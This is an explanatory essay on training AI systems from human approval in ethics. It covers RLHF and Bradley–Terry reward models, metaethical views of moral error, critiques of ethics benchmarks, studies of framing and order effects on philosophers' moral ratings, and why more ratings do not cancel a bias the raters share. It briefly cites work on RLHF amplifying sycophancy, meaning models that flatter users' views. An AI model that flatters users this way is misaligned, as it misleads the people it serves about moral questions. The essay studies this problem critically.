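# Learning values from human approval in domains without external feedback

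## What approval training is, and what it means for ethics to lack an external check

Approval training trains an AI system to produce outputs that human raters prefer, or that a statistical model fitted to their ratings scores highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers use approval training because much of what people want from an AI system is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a tactful refusal, but most people can pick the better of two attempts.

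Many fields have external checks, which are ways to show that an answer is wrong without relying on anyone's approval. Code that a programmer admires may crash, and a move that a chess player approves of may lose the game. Proof checkers and laboratory experiments are also external checks. In ethics, however, the usual way to check a verdict is to ask more people what they think of it. If those people share an inclination that they would reject after careful thought, the system can learn it from their approval, and more approval of the same kind will not reveal it.

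### From two answers to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three stages. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

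Suppose a user writes that she lied when she told her brother she liked the painting he gave her, and asks whether this was wrong. The developers sample two answers from the language model. Answer A excuses the lie because it spared the brother's feelings, while answer B says he deserved an honest reply, kindly put. A rater then chooses one. Some interfaces let the rater record the strength of the preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training, so a rater who barely preferred A leaves the same record as one who found B appalling. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer is often not correct, since the rater only preferred it to the alternative and both may be wrong.

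The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. To connect its numbers with the raters' choices, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. Equal rewards give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of about 1.1 gives 75 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 per cent. To fit the reward model, developers start with the raters' choices and search for rewards that make those choices as probable as possible. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that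 the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.29 if that probability was 75 per cent and 1.39 if it was 25 per cent.

Nobody observes the reward directly. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains, developers infer it from comparisons, which can only determine differences in reward between answers. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. The scale therefore has no zero point, and a high reward does not mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense. Pooled choices also don't show whether raters were unsure or divided. If answer A wins three comparisons in four, every rater may have been wavering, or three quarters of them may firmly hold one moral view and the rest another. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*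 (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, the reward stands for whatever aspects of the answer the annotator happens to be using.

In the last stage the developers optimise the language model against the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the model's distribution over answers before this stage. In the idealised case the best solution has a simple form:

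$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The new probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training favours high-reward answers over those the base policy would give. If the base policy produced A and B equally often and A's reward is 1.1 higher, then β = 1 makes A three times as common as B, and β = 2 makes it nine times as common. Practical training algorithms only approximate this solution. Developers can also apply pressure without further training by sampling several answers from the base policy and returning the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers increases the pressure.

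### Three tasks and what could expose a wrong answer

This pipeline works the same way whatever the prompt is about, but subjects differ in whether anything outside the pipeline could show that the raters chose badly.

Suppose raters approve of a function for sorting dates. A programmer can still run it against a set of tests, and it fails if it puts 2 March before 1 March. This check also depends on human judgement, because people decide what the function is for and choose the tests, which may be incomplete. But they do this before seeing the answer, and a machine does the comparing. Developers can also drop the raters and train directly on the test results. Lambert describes this newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as part of the training of current models, alongside RLHF.

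A medical forecast is harder to check. A doctor asks how likely a patient with mildly impaired kidneys is to need dialysis within ten years, and raters prefer a calm, well-explained answer of 2 per cent to a clumsy one of 8. Nobody can show at the time that they chose badly, and one patient's outcome would not settle it later, since unlikely things happen. But if hospital records ten years on show that 80 of 1,000 such patients needed dialysis, the approved answer was too low, however much the raters liked it. These records may well arrive after the developers have retired the model. Until then, unless older records cover the question, training on such forecasts has to rely on approval.

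In the painting example, many facts bear on the raters' verdict about the lie. The brother may find out, he may say that he would rather have heard the truth, or he may be encouraged and send more paintings. Any of these could show that an answer rested on a false premise. But suppose the raters know all such facts and still favour Answer A. No test or later outcome can then settle whether sparing his feelings justified deceiving him. A larger panel, a panel of philosophers, or the same raters after a week's thought might reach a better verdict, but it would still be a human judgement.

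Shapira and colleagues argue that when unit tests or a proof checker supply the reward, a reward that favours bad answers is best understood as a failure of specification, because a correct verifier would have told the good answers from the bad. When the reward comes from preferences, the same skew reflects statistical tendencies in the people who gave the feedback, and the reward model may fit its data perfectly well.

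### What it could mean for a value to be mistaken

The lie might have no external check for either of two reasons, which are easily confused. There may be no fact about whether it was permissible, just as there is arguably no fact about whether coriander tastes nice. Or there may be a fact that people can reach only through moral judgement. A fact can exist without anyone having access to it. For example, an exact number of people were in Rome on the day Caesar died, but no surviving record gives it.

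The training pipeline works the same way whichever of these is true, because the reward model receives only approval. But the answer affects what we can hope to find out. If there is a fact about whether the lie was wrong, agreement between people who started with very different views might count as evidence of it, and a person can sensibly be 60 per cent confident that the lie was wrong. If there is no such fact, "mistaken" needs some other meaning before anyone can say that a system has learned a mistaken value. Metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are, offers several such meanings.

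A moral realist thinks that "the lie was wrong" is true or false regardless of local conventions or what anyone thinks or feels about it. On this view, a value is mistaken if it doesn't fit the moral facts, so everyone can be mistaken at once and remain so after careful reflection, as careful astronomers were once wrong about the planets. Approval is then at best evidence of the moral facts, and training uses it as a proxy for them.

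Constructivists think that moral truth is determined by what valuers would accept under some procedure. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. For constructivists, a value that people hold now is mistaken if the procedure would not produce it. A whole population may be mistaken because it has never gone through the procedure. Values can therefore be right or wrong, but the standard is not beyond all possible human judgement. Disputes are then about how to design the procedure and who takes part.

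Others think there is no moral truth for a verdict to match. Emotivists take "the lie was wrong" to express an attitude, which can no more be true or false than a groan can. Error theorists think such sentences claim to state facts but always fail, because there are no moral facts. Emotivists and error theorists can't call a value mistaken in the realist's sense, but they can still find fault with it. A person's disapproval may depend on a false belief about what happened, conflict with attitudes she holds more firmly, or respond to something she would dismiss if she noticed it. In such cases, her own standards give her reason to change her mind.

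### Noise and systematic bias

People on all sides can use that last kind of fault to define systematic bias. It is a tendency, shared by many raters, to judge by a feature that they would reject as irrelevant on reflection. Noise is scatter with no common direction, as when one rater is tired and another has just quarrelled with her brother. Over many ratings noise largely cancels out, but a bias remains after averaging because it pushes most of the raters the same way.

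Length is a convenient example. Lambert lists a taste for verbose answers among the known biases of preference data, along with a tendency to be swayed by how an answer begins. Hardly anyone, asked outright, would say that a longer excuse makes a lie more excusable. But suppose that raters would split evenly over the brother's painting if both answers were equally long, and that the longer answer wins three times in four. The reward model will then score the longer answer about 1.1 higher. It would give the same lead to a genuine moral consideration that moved the same share of raters, and you can't tell from the comparisons alone which of the two it has learned.

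A realist can treat this rejection as evidence that length has nothing to do with the moral facts. A constructivist can say that no reasonable procedure would let length count. Someone who doesn't believe in moral truth can point to the conflict between what moves the raters and what they are willing to stand by. All three agree that the influence of length is an error, though they disagree about what ethics is. Drift can be defined in the same way, as the movement of a system's moral verdicts, over training or successive versions, away from what its raters would endorse on reflection.

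The definition is open to dispute because it depends on the words "on reflection", and reflection may lead people to different conclusions. Many people judge causing harm more harshly than allowing equal harm. When they examine this distinction, some give it up and others become more convinced of it. The result may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, how much time they have, and the company they keep. When careful people remain divided, it seems better to report a moral disagreement than to call one side biased, and anyone who claims bias should say whose reflection they are appealing to. A realist will add that the definition misses some errors, because people could reflect at length and still endorse something false.

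*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) defines moral reflection as the capacity to examine one's own moral framework and revise it when inconsistencies appear. Lu denies that adjusting outputs to outside feedback qualifies. In Lu's example, a military drone that learns in simulation to spare field medics has only found a way to earn more points. Whether a language model could come to reflect is an open question, but Lu's criteria leave room for a future system to do so because they concern what a system can do, not what it feels. Either way, the training signal records which of two answers raters chose, and the data doesn't include the reflection that would correct those choices unless somebody adds it.

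### The argument against ethics benchmarks

If verdicts can be scored only against approval, it is doubtful that anyone can measure how ethical a system is. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that it is impossible. They define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for scoring models on it. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that showed players unavoidable road accidents and asked which outcome was more acceptable, such as whether a self-driving car should spare its passengers or the pedestrians. A developer could score a car's software by its agreement with the average player, but that score would measure what some people say they want, which does not determine what the car ought to do. Moreover, philosophers design such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so a well-designed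 dilemma has no agreed answer.

LaCroix and Luccioni claim that anyone who benchmarks ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people have access to them, and that neither assumption can be taken for granted. They consider the objection that an image classifier can learn to recognise unicorns, although there are none. They answer that pictures of unicorns do exist, and people largely agree on what counts as one. The moral counterpart would be data on social conventions, which a developer may benchmark so long as nobody then advertises the product as ethical. They think benchmarks fail even if moral realism is true, because no dataset can cover the long tail of rare situations. They would prefer researchers to talk about values rather than ethics, and to state which values and whose.

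The long-tail argument seems to prove too much. Software and medicine also have rare cases, which are a good reason not to treat a high test score as a guarantee, but nobody concludes that the tests measure nothing. The objection about proxies is harder to answer. A constructivist can reply that a standard exists, but to use it as a benchmark she would need the results of her procedure, which a crowd's first reactions don't provide.

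*EEFA* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating the ethics of AI agents, takes the opposite view, that a measurement's reliability depends on how well the rubric is specified and not on the subject. The framework divides each ethical dimension into three to five concrete criteria, each scored on a three-point scale, so that different scorers should give similar scores. The paper has not yet shown that they do. Even if it did, this kind of reliability is only agreement between scorers, which can result from a shared bias.

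A more modest reply is to give up the overall score and keep the tests that need no list of correct verdicts. One such test is for consistency. A tester can ask about the brother's painting and then about a sister's, with everything else unchanged. If the model excuses one lie and condemns the other, but can't point to a difference that matters, something has gone wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which answer was better. Testers can also check factual premises. If a model excuses white lies on the ground that people seldom find out, psychologists can investigate whether that is true. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) calls for tests of whether a model notices that it lacks a relevant piece of information. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluations of moral reasoning, calls for datasets that set out what each moral theory endorses. A tester can check whether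 a model has applied utilitarianism correctly even if nobody can say whether utilitarianism is true.

Several researchers would also examine the reasons for a verdict. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* separates moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) applies a similar distinction to data, comparing the labels that people and models give to a case separately from the reasons they offer. This could expose a model that reaches the popular verdict for an odd reason. But if the model's reasons are judged against the reasons people give, the evaluation still depends indirectly on human approval.

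Consistency and factual accuracy do not depend on approval in this way, and checking for either can reveal a defective answer, but these checks can miss a bias that is applied consistently. A system that always favours the longer argument, whether a brother or a sister makes it, and gets its facts right will pass unless the tester already suspects a length bias and varies the length.

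## Systematic biases in human moral judgement

Testers have to suspect a bias before they can look for it, and five are especially likely to affect moral ratings. People judge a case differently depending on how it is worded and what they read just before it. They tend to condemn harm caused by acting more than equal harm caused by not acting. They pay little attention to how many are affected, they favour their own group or species, and they prefer answers that flatter them. Calling these tendencies biases assumes that people would reject their influence on reflection. Almost everybody would reject the influence of wording and order, but many people who have reflected at length defend partiality towards family.

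### Wording and order

In a classic framing experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the first option 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72 per cent of people chose the option with the certain outcome, compared with 22 per cent in the second group.

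Most framing effects are smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described a moral choice in positive terms, such as lives saved, and in negative terms, such as lives lost. When separate groups saw the two wordings, their average answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced the gap to 0.22. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the group with the higher average would then give a higher answer than a random member of the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the wording had no effect.

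Framing experiments test consistency, so they can reveal mistakes without a list of correct verdicts. Researchers disagree about how much these mistakes matter. The philosopher Joshua May argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues reject his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) and argue that framing would be a problem even if he were right.

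Order effects usually involve pairs of cases, such as Switch and Push. In both, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In Push, she can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, which kills him. People who read Push first usually condemn the pushing and then judge the switching harshly too. People who read Switch first tend to accept the switching, but this does little to soften their view of the pushing. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* found the same asymmetry when participants had to grant or refuse applications in two legal cases. They mostly granted one application if they read it first and refused it if they read it second, while order hardly affected their view of the other.

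This may be partly reasonable, since a person who condemns Push and then Switch may be trying to be consistent. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell take order effects as evidence that people revise their moral opinions in this way. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, a critique of their work, notes that their evidence for the general claim comes from only three papers, all on order effects. But even if the participants are reasoning consistently, they reach different conclusions because they saw the cases in a different order, and hardly anyone would accept that as a reason for a moral judgement.

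### Whether expert raters would do better

A developer who worries about such effects might hire moral philosophers as raters. Schwitzgebel and Cushman first tested whether philosophers are less susceptible in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), and found that the order of cases shifted philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of two groups of non-philosophers. Cushman and Greene (2011), describing the study before publication, reported that it included about 280 philosophers, all with a master's degree or doctorate in the subject. Participants read pairs of cases in one order or the other. Some pairs were trolley problems like Push and Switch. Others concerned moral luck, as when two people drive drunk and only one kills somebody, or compared harmful acts with harmful omissions.

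At the end the participants judged some general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. This would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who read Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases influenced answers in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases, the gap widened to 70 against 28 per cent. Among those with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics, it was 62 against 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel concludes that many of the philosophers chose a principle afterwards to fit verdicts that order had already influenced. Adjusting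 principles to fit verdicts on cases is a respectable method in ethics, but it can't correct verdicts caused by the order of the questions.

The second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Half were told to weigh arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing each case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

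| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, participants thought that diverting the boxcar was slightly good if they read about it first and slightly bad if they read about it second. The share who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push did. With Drop in place of Push, the shares were 46 and 70 per cent. The study found no significant difference between philosophers and other participants in how far order moved their ratings, though it was large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small one.

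Participants also chose between a safe and a risky programme in two disaster scenarios modelled on the disease problem. In the first scenario each participant read, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording described deaths and 32 per cent when it described lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the philosophers' choices would give the gamble a reward about 0.75 lower than the safe programme's under the wording about saving, and about 1.3 higher under the wording about dying. Rewording the question would therefore change the difference in reward by about 2.1, although the prospects are identical.

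Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took, to a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, but did not reduce the effects of order or framing. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said they already had a stable opinion were just as susceptible to order effects as other philosophers. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the share rose from 42 to 52 per cent. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, but it does not suggest that specialists are less affected by order.

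Unlike the first study, the 2015 study found no effect of order on philosophers' endorsement of double effect. 59 per cent endorsed it when Switch came first and 62 per cent when Switch came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the different mix of cases may explain the change, but the earlier result may also have been a fluke or an overestimate. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects their principles.

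The participants may have been responding sensibly to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it makes sense to prefer the safe programme when the wording is about people saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the second disaster used the same phrases, so the same preference should have appeared just as strongly there, but the answers moved closer to an even split. They also think that experts on framing would have known that the numbers were meant exactly.

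These results are consistent with defining a systematic bias as something raters would reject on reflection. Reflection did not help here, but the participants were reflecting on the boxcar, not on the influence of order. A philosopher can think hard about a case without noticing that the previous one is affecting her, and still be dismayed when somebody shows her the data. So giving raters more time, or telling them to think carefully, is not the same as asking them whether they accept the influences on their judgement.

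Later results are slightly more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier could make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement that he should do so depended on whether the sentence ended with the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while the wording had no significant effect on philosophers. It did affect philosophers' answers to a version of the disease problem. Over all five scenarios, the wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not significant. One of the researchers later acknowledged that the shark result would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons,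 though he expected it to replicate.

*On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath, 2022) reviews this and other work and concludes that philosophers' supposed expertise in judging cases is largely a myth. In one experiment, moral philosophers gave different verdicts on pushing a man in front of a train after seeing a version with four extra options, although both versions included the options of pushing him and doing nothing. In another, 29 per cent of philosophers gave inconsistent answers to variants of a thought experiment about a machine that supplies pleasant experiences. Later work has found priming effects unreliable, which casts doubt on an early report that a smell of disinfectant changed philosophers' moral verdicts.

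Horvath explains the lack of expertise by arguing that expertise usually depends on prompt, clear and reliable feedback. Chess players get such feedback over thousands of positions, from stronger players and computers, and one study found that order effects swayed chess masters but not grandmasters. Philosophers usually get no feedback on whether an irrelevant feature has influenced their verdicts. Developers came to rely on raters because they lacked the same kind of external check.

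Philosophers could still be useful in other ways. Horvath thinks that they mostly support their verdicts with arguments rather than intuition, and their written arguments might contain considerations that lay raters had missed. A preference between two answers doesn't include those arguments. The experiments also resemble rating work more than philosophy, since raters may spend all day judging short cases in quick succession, which philosophers seldom do.

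### Omissions, numbers, groups and flattery

The woman with the painting could mislead her brother by telling him that she likes it, or by staying silent when a friend wrongly assures him that she does. Either way, her motive and his false belief are the same. A rater who prefers the answer recommending silence may be treating the omission as less bad than the act. An experimenter testing for omission bias has to keep motive, foresight and outcome equal, because in ordinary life a harmful act often reveals worse intentions than a harmful omission.

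Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study measured how the order of cases affects moral judgements about acts and omissions, not the average gap between those judgements. One pair of cases contrasted snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer him your own. The order of the cases changed how non-philosophers answered when asked whether acts and omissions differ morally, but not how philosophers did. Schwitzgebel calls the results for the act-omission distinction messy, but they suggest that order can affect judgements about omissions whether or not the distinction is sound.

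Neglect of numbers is easiest to see when separate groups judge different quantities. If one group would give £20 to save 2,000 birds and another would give £20 to save 200,000, something has gone wrong, even if we can't say what a bird is worth. Preference data may hide this fault, because a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and may never see that prompt with a different number. The neglect still affects the comparison when the answers involve different numbers, for instance if one recommends paying for a named child's operation and the other recommends vaccines that would save fifty children. A rater who picks the first may be moved by the child's story and hardly consider the fifty others.

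Few people would defend ignoring the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, but some people give numbers little weight on principle. Some philosophers deny that any number of mild headaches could outweigh one death, and some deny that we must always save the larger group. A rater who holds such a view has considered the number and decided not to count it in the usual way. A rater who has neglected the number would normally change her answer when somebody pointed it out.

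People favour their own side in several ways, which they assess very differently. A rater may be more lenient towards a liar from her own country, give an animal's pain less weight than a person's, or think that a father should rescue his own child before a stranger's. Not every plausible form of partiality is supported by the evidence. One study reported that philosophers judged the same conduct differently depending on whether the description had them act or watch somebody else act. Horvath and Wiegmann tested this effect as one of their five and found no sign of it in philosophers or laypeople, although their study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting it.

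The last tendency is to prefer answers that flatter the rater. It is most direct when the rater is also the user who asked the question. If the woman with the painting rates the two answers herself, she reads in A that she was kind and in B that her brother deserved better. But a hired rater who has told similar lies may also find A more agreeable, and the rater is unlikely to notice this tendency in herself. Horvath points to research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to accept that other people are biased while resisting evidence of one's own bias.

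Almost nobody thinks a moral verdict becomes more correct because it pleases the person who hears it. But kindness is a value, and a rater may reasonably prefer an answer that is gentle with somebody who already feels guilty. To separate this preference for tact from a preference for being told one did nothing wrong, a tester can compare two equally warm answers to someone who lied, only one of which excuses the lie.

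### Evolutionary debunking arguments

Some philosophers argue that even a value people firmly endorse may be suspect because of where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

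Evolutionary debunking arguments have a causal premise, that natural selection has strongly shaped some or all of our values, and an epistemic premise, that natural selection does not track moral truth. The reason for the second premise is that a tendency spreads if it helps its bearers to reproduce, whether or not the corresponding moral belief is true. The conclusion is that the values in question are unjustified, though this does not show that they are false.

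Local versions of the argument target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use one against egoism but argue that impartial benevolence escapes it. François Jaquet uses one against giving humans special moral weight. Others have targeted the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and the rules about harming that utilitarians reject. Global versions target a whole domain, such as morality. Joyce argues that we can explain our moral beliefs as products of a capacity that evolved to promote cooperation, without supposing that any of them are true. Sharon Street argues that if moral facts existed independently of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for natural selection to have led us to them.

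Critics object that the argument overgeneralises. Natural selection also shaped our eyesight and our ability to count, and we don't distrust them for that reason. Debunkers can answer that an animal is more likely to survive if it sees the cliff in front of it, so the epistemic premise fails for eyesight. It is harder to explain why knowing a moral truth would help an animal survive if its attitudes didn't already favour acting in line with that truth.

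The objection does more damage to local versions of the argument. Natural selection may explain why parents favour their children, but it also seems to explain why people think pain is bad. Anyone who uses the argument against partiality but still holds that pain is bad has to show that the belief about pain has better support. Otherwise the local argument becomes a global one and leaves us no basis for correcting our values. Dale and Saad add that when an argument threatens so many of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs.

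The argument's force also depends on what morality is. If moral facts depend on our attitudes, as constructivists think, the evolutionary origin of those attitudes doesn't by itself count against them. Table manners, for example, aren't mistaken just because another history would have produced different ones. Street herself takes her argument to support constructivism, not the view that all our values are mistaken. Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial and suggest that a parliament of moral theories should handle such disputes. These arguments may give a person reason to be less confident in her partiality to kin or to humans, but they don't show that she would disown it on reflection, so they can't establish that it is a systematic bias in the sense used here.

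### Which biases are errors

The table sorts the tendencies from most to least widely disowned. The order is based on philosophical debate, not a survey, and the order of neighbouring rows is open to dispute.

| Tendency | How widely people disown it | What its defenders can say |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a verdict with order or equivalent wording | Almost universally | The two versions were not really equivalent, or the earlier case taught the reader something relevant |
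| Preferring a verdict because it flatters the judge | Almost universally, once noticed | Tact and reassurance have value, though they do not make a verdict correct |
| Ignoring how many are affected | Widely | Some harms do not add up, and numbers do not always decide whom to save |
| Judging harmful acts worse than equally harmful omissions | Seriously disputed | People have stronger claims not to be harmed than to be helped |
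| Giving humans priority over other animals | Seriously disputed, with wide public support for some priority | Human capacities and relationships matter morally |
| Giving priority to one's own family | Seldom disowned outright | Special duties are part of what it means to be a parent or friend |

Where favouring one's own nation or ethnic group belongs in the table depends on what the partiality is supposed to justify. Most people would disown judging a lie more leniently because the liar shares their ethnicity, but many would defend giving fellow citizens priority in public spending.

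The dispute over acts and omissions shows why the lower rows need care. Defenders of the distinction say that if failing to save a stranger were as bad as killing one, nobody could spend money on a holiday without doing something terrible. Critics reply that the stranger dies in both cases, and that a bystander who could easily have thrown a rope has little excuse. Neither side is simply overlooking something. A developer therefore takes a position either by removing the distinction entirely from a reward model, which imposes the critics' view, or by leaving it alone, which adopts whatever view the raters favoured.

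Even a defensible value can come with an influence on judgement that its defenders would reject. A philosopher who believes that acts are worse than omissions has no reason to want the order of the cases to affect how much worse she judges acts to be. A parent who thinks she may put her own children ahead of strangers need not think that her children's lies are more honest than other people's. For the lower rows, then, partiality in a system's verdicts is not enough to show an error, but a tester may find one by checking whether the partiality varies with features that both sides of the dispute consider irrelevant.

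## Why more ratings do not remove a bias that raters share

If omission bias has affected a developer's data, collecting more ratings would reduce the noise but not the bias. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the larger dataset would estimate the raters' biased preferences more precisely.

### More data and the wrong sign

Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill 5 in every 10,000. A parent asks a language model whether to vaccinate her child. Answer A recommends the vaccine and answer B recommends against it. Some raters will hesitate over A because vaccinating might cause the child's death, while declining could only fail to prevent it.

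Suppose also that on reflection the raters would favour A by 0.5 units of reward, so that A would win 62 per cent of comparisons. When they actually rate the answers, a shared omission bias takes 0.9 off A's lead. Whether the distinction between acts and omissions matters is disputed, so the example simply stipulates that these raters would disown its influence here. The chance that a rater chooses A is then:

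$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(0.5 - 0.9) = \sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$$

The reward model receives only the choices. If a share p of n raters choose A, the rewards that make their choices most probable differ by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −0.4 when p is 40 per cent. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move this estimate, is roughly:

$$SE \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

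| Ratings | Standard error | Range that covers 95% of estimates | Typical distance from the reflective value of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.80 to 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | −0.53 to −0.27 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | −0.44 to −0.36 | 0.90 |

With 100 ratings, a cautious developer might conclude that the raters are roughly evenly split. With 10,000, she can be almost certain that they prefer B, and she would be right. But if she uses their preference to judge what they would endorse on reflection, the extra 9,900 ratings have made her more confident of the wrong answer and hardly any closer to the right one. Later training will then favour answers like B.

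If the bias were 0.3 instead of 0.9, A would keep a lead of 0.2. More ratings would make it clearer that A is better, but they would still understate its lead.

These figures assume that raters judge independently, but in practice many of them work for the same company, follow the same instructions and see similar material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider whether distressing work changes what raters prefer. In their model, strain affects a fraction f of the ratings and changes the probability of preferring an answer by δ in those ratings, so the average preference moves by fδ. Collecting more ratings does not reduce this shift, even if the raters are independent.

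Separately from any shared bias, correlation between raters makes each extra rating less informative. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. On the same assumptions, the 10,000 ratings in the vaccine example would be worth about 480 independent ones, and the standard error would be 0.09, not 0.02. A developer who overlooked this would be overconfident in an estimate that the shared bias had already made wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration. They note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and they have no direct evidence that strain affects preference ratings.

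### Condorcet's jury theorem

The belief that large groups judge well has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is greater than one half, and that the voters are independent, so that learning that one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

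$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Under Condorcet's assumptions this probability rises as voters join and approaches 1. If p is less than one half, the same formula shows it falling towards 0. In the vaccine example p is 62 per cent without the bias and 40 per cent with it:

| Independent raters | Chance that the majority favours vaccinating, without the bias | Chance with the bias |
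|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 40% |
| 11 | 80% | 25% |
| 101 | 99% | 2% |

The theorem also requires an option that is correct whatever the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, 2021) points out that this doesn't require moral realism, since a constructivist standard would do if it is settled before the vote. In the vaccine example, "correct" means what the raters would endorse on reflection, so the theorem applies and the problem is the value of p.

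If omission bias misleads raters about some moral questions, their votes are not independent in the way the theorem requires, even if they are right about most questions and p is above one half on average. When one rater gets a question wrong, that question is more likely to be one of the misleading ones, so the other raters are more likely to have got it wrong too. Secret ballots don't help, because the same bias can affect voters who never influence one another.

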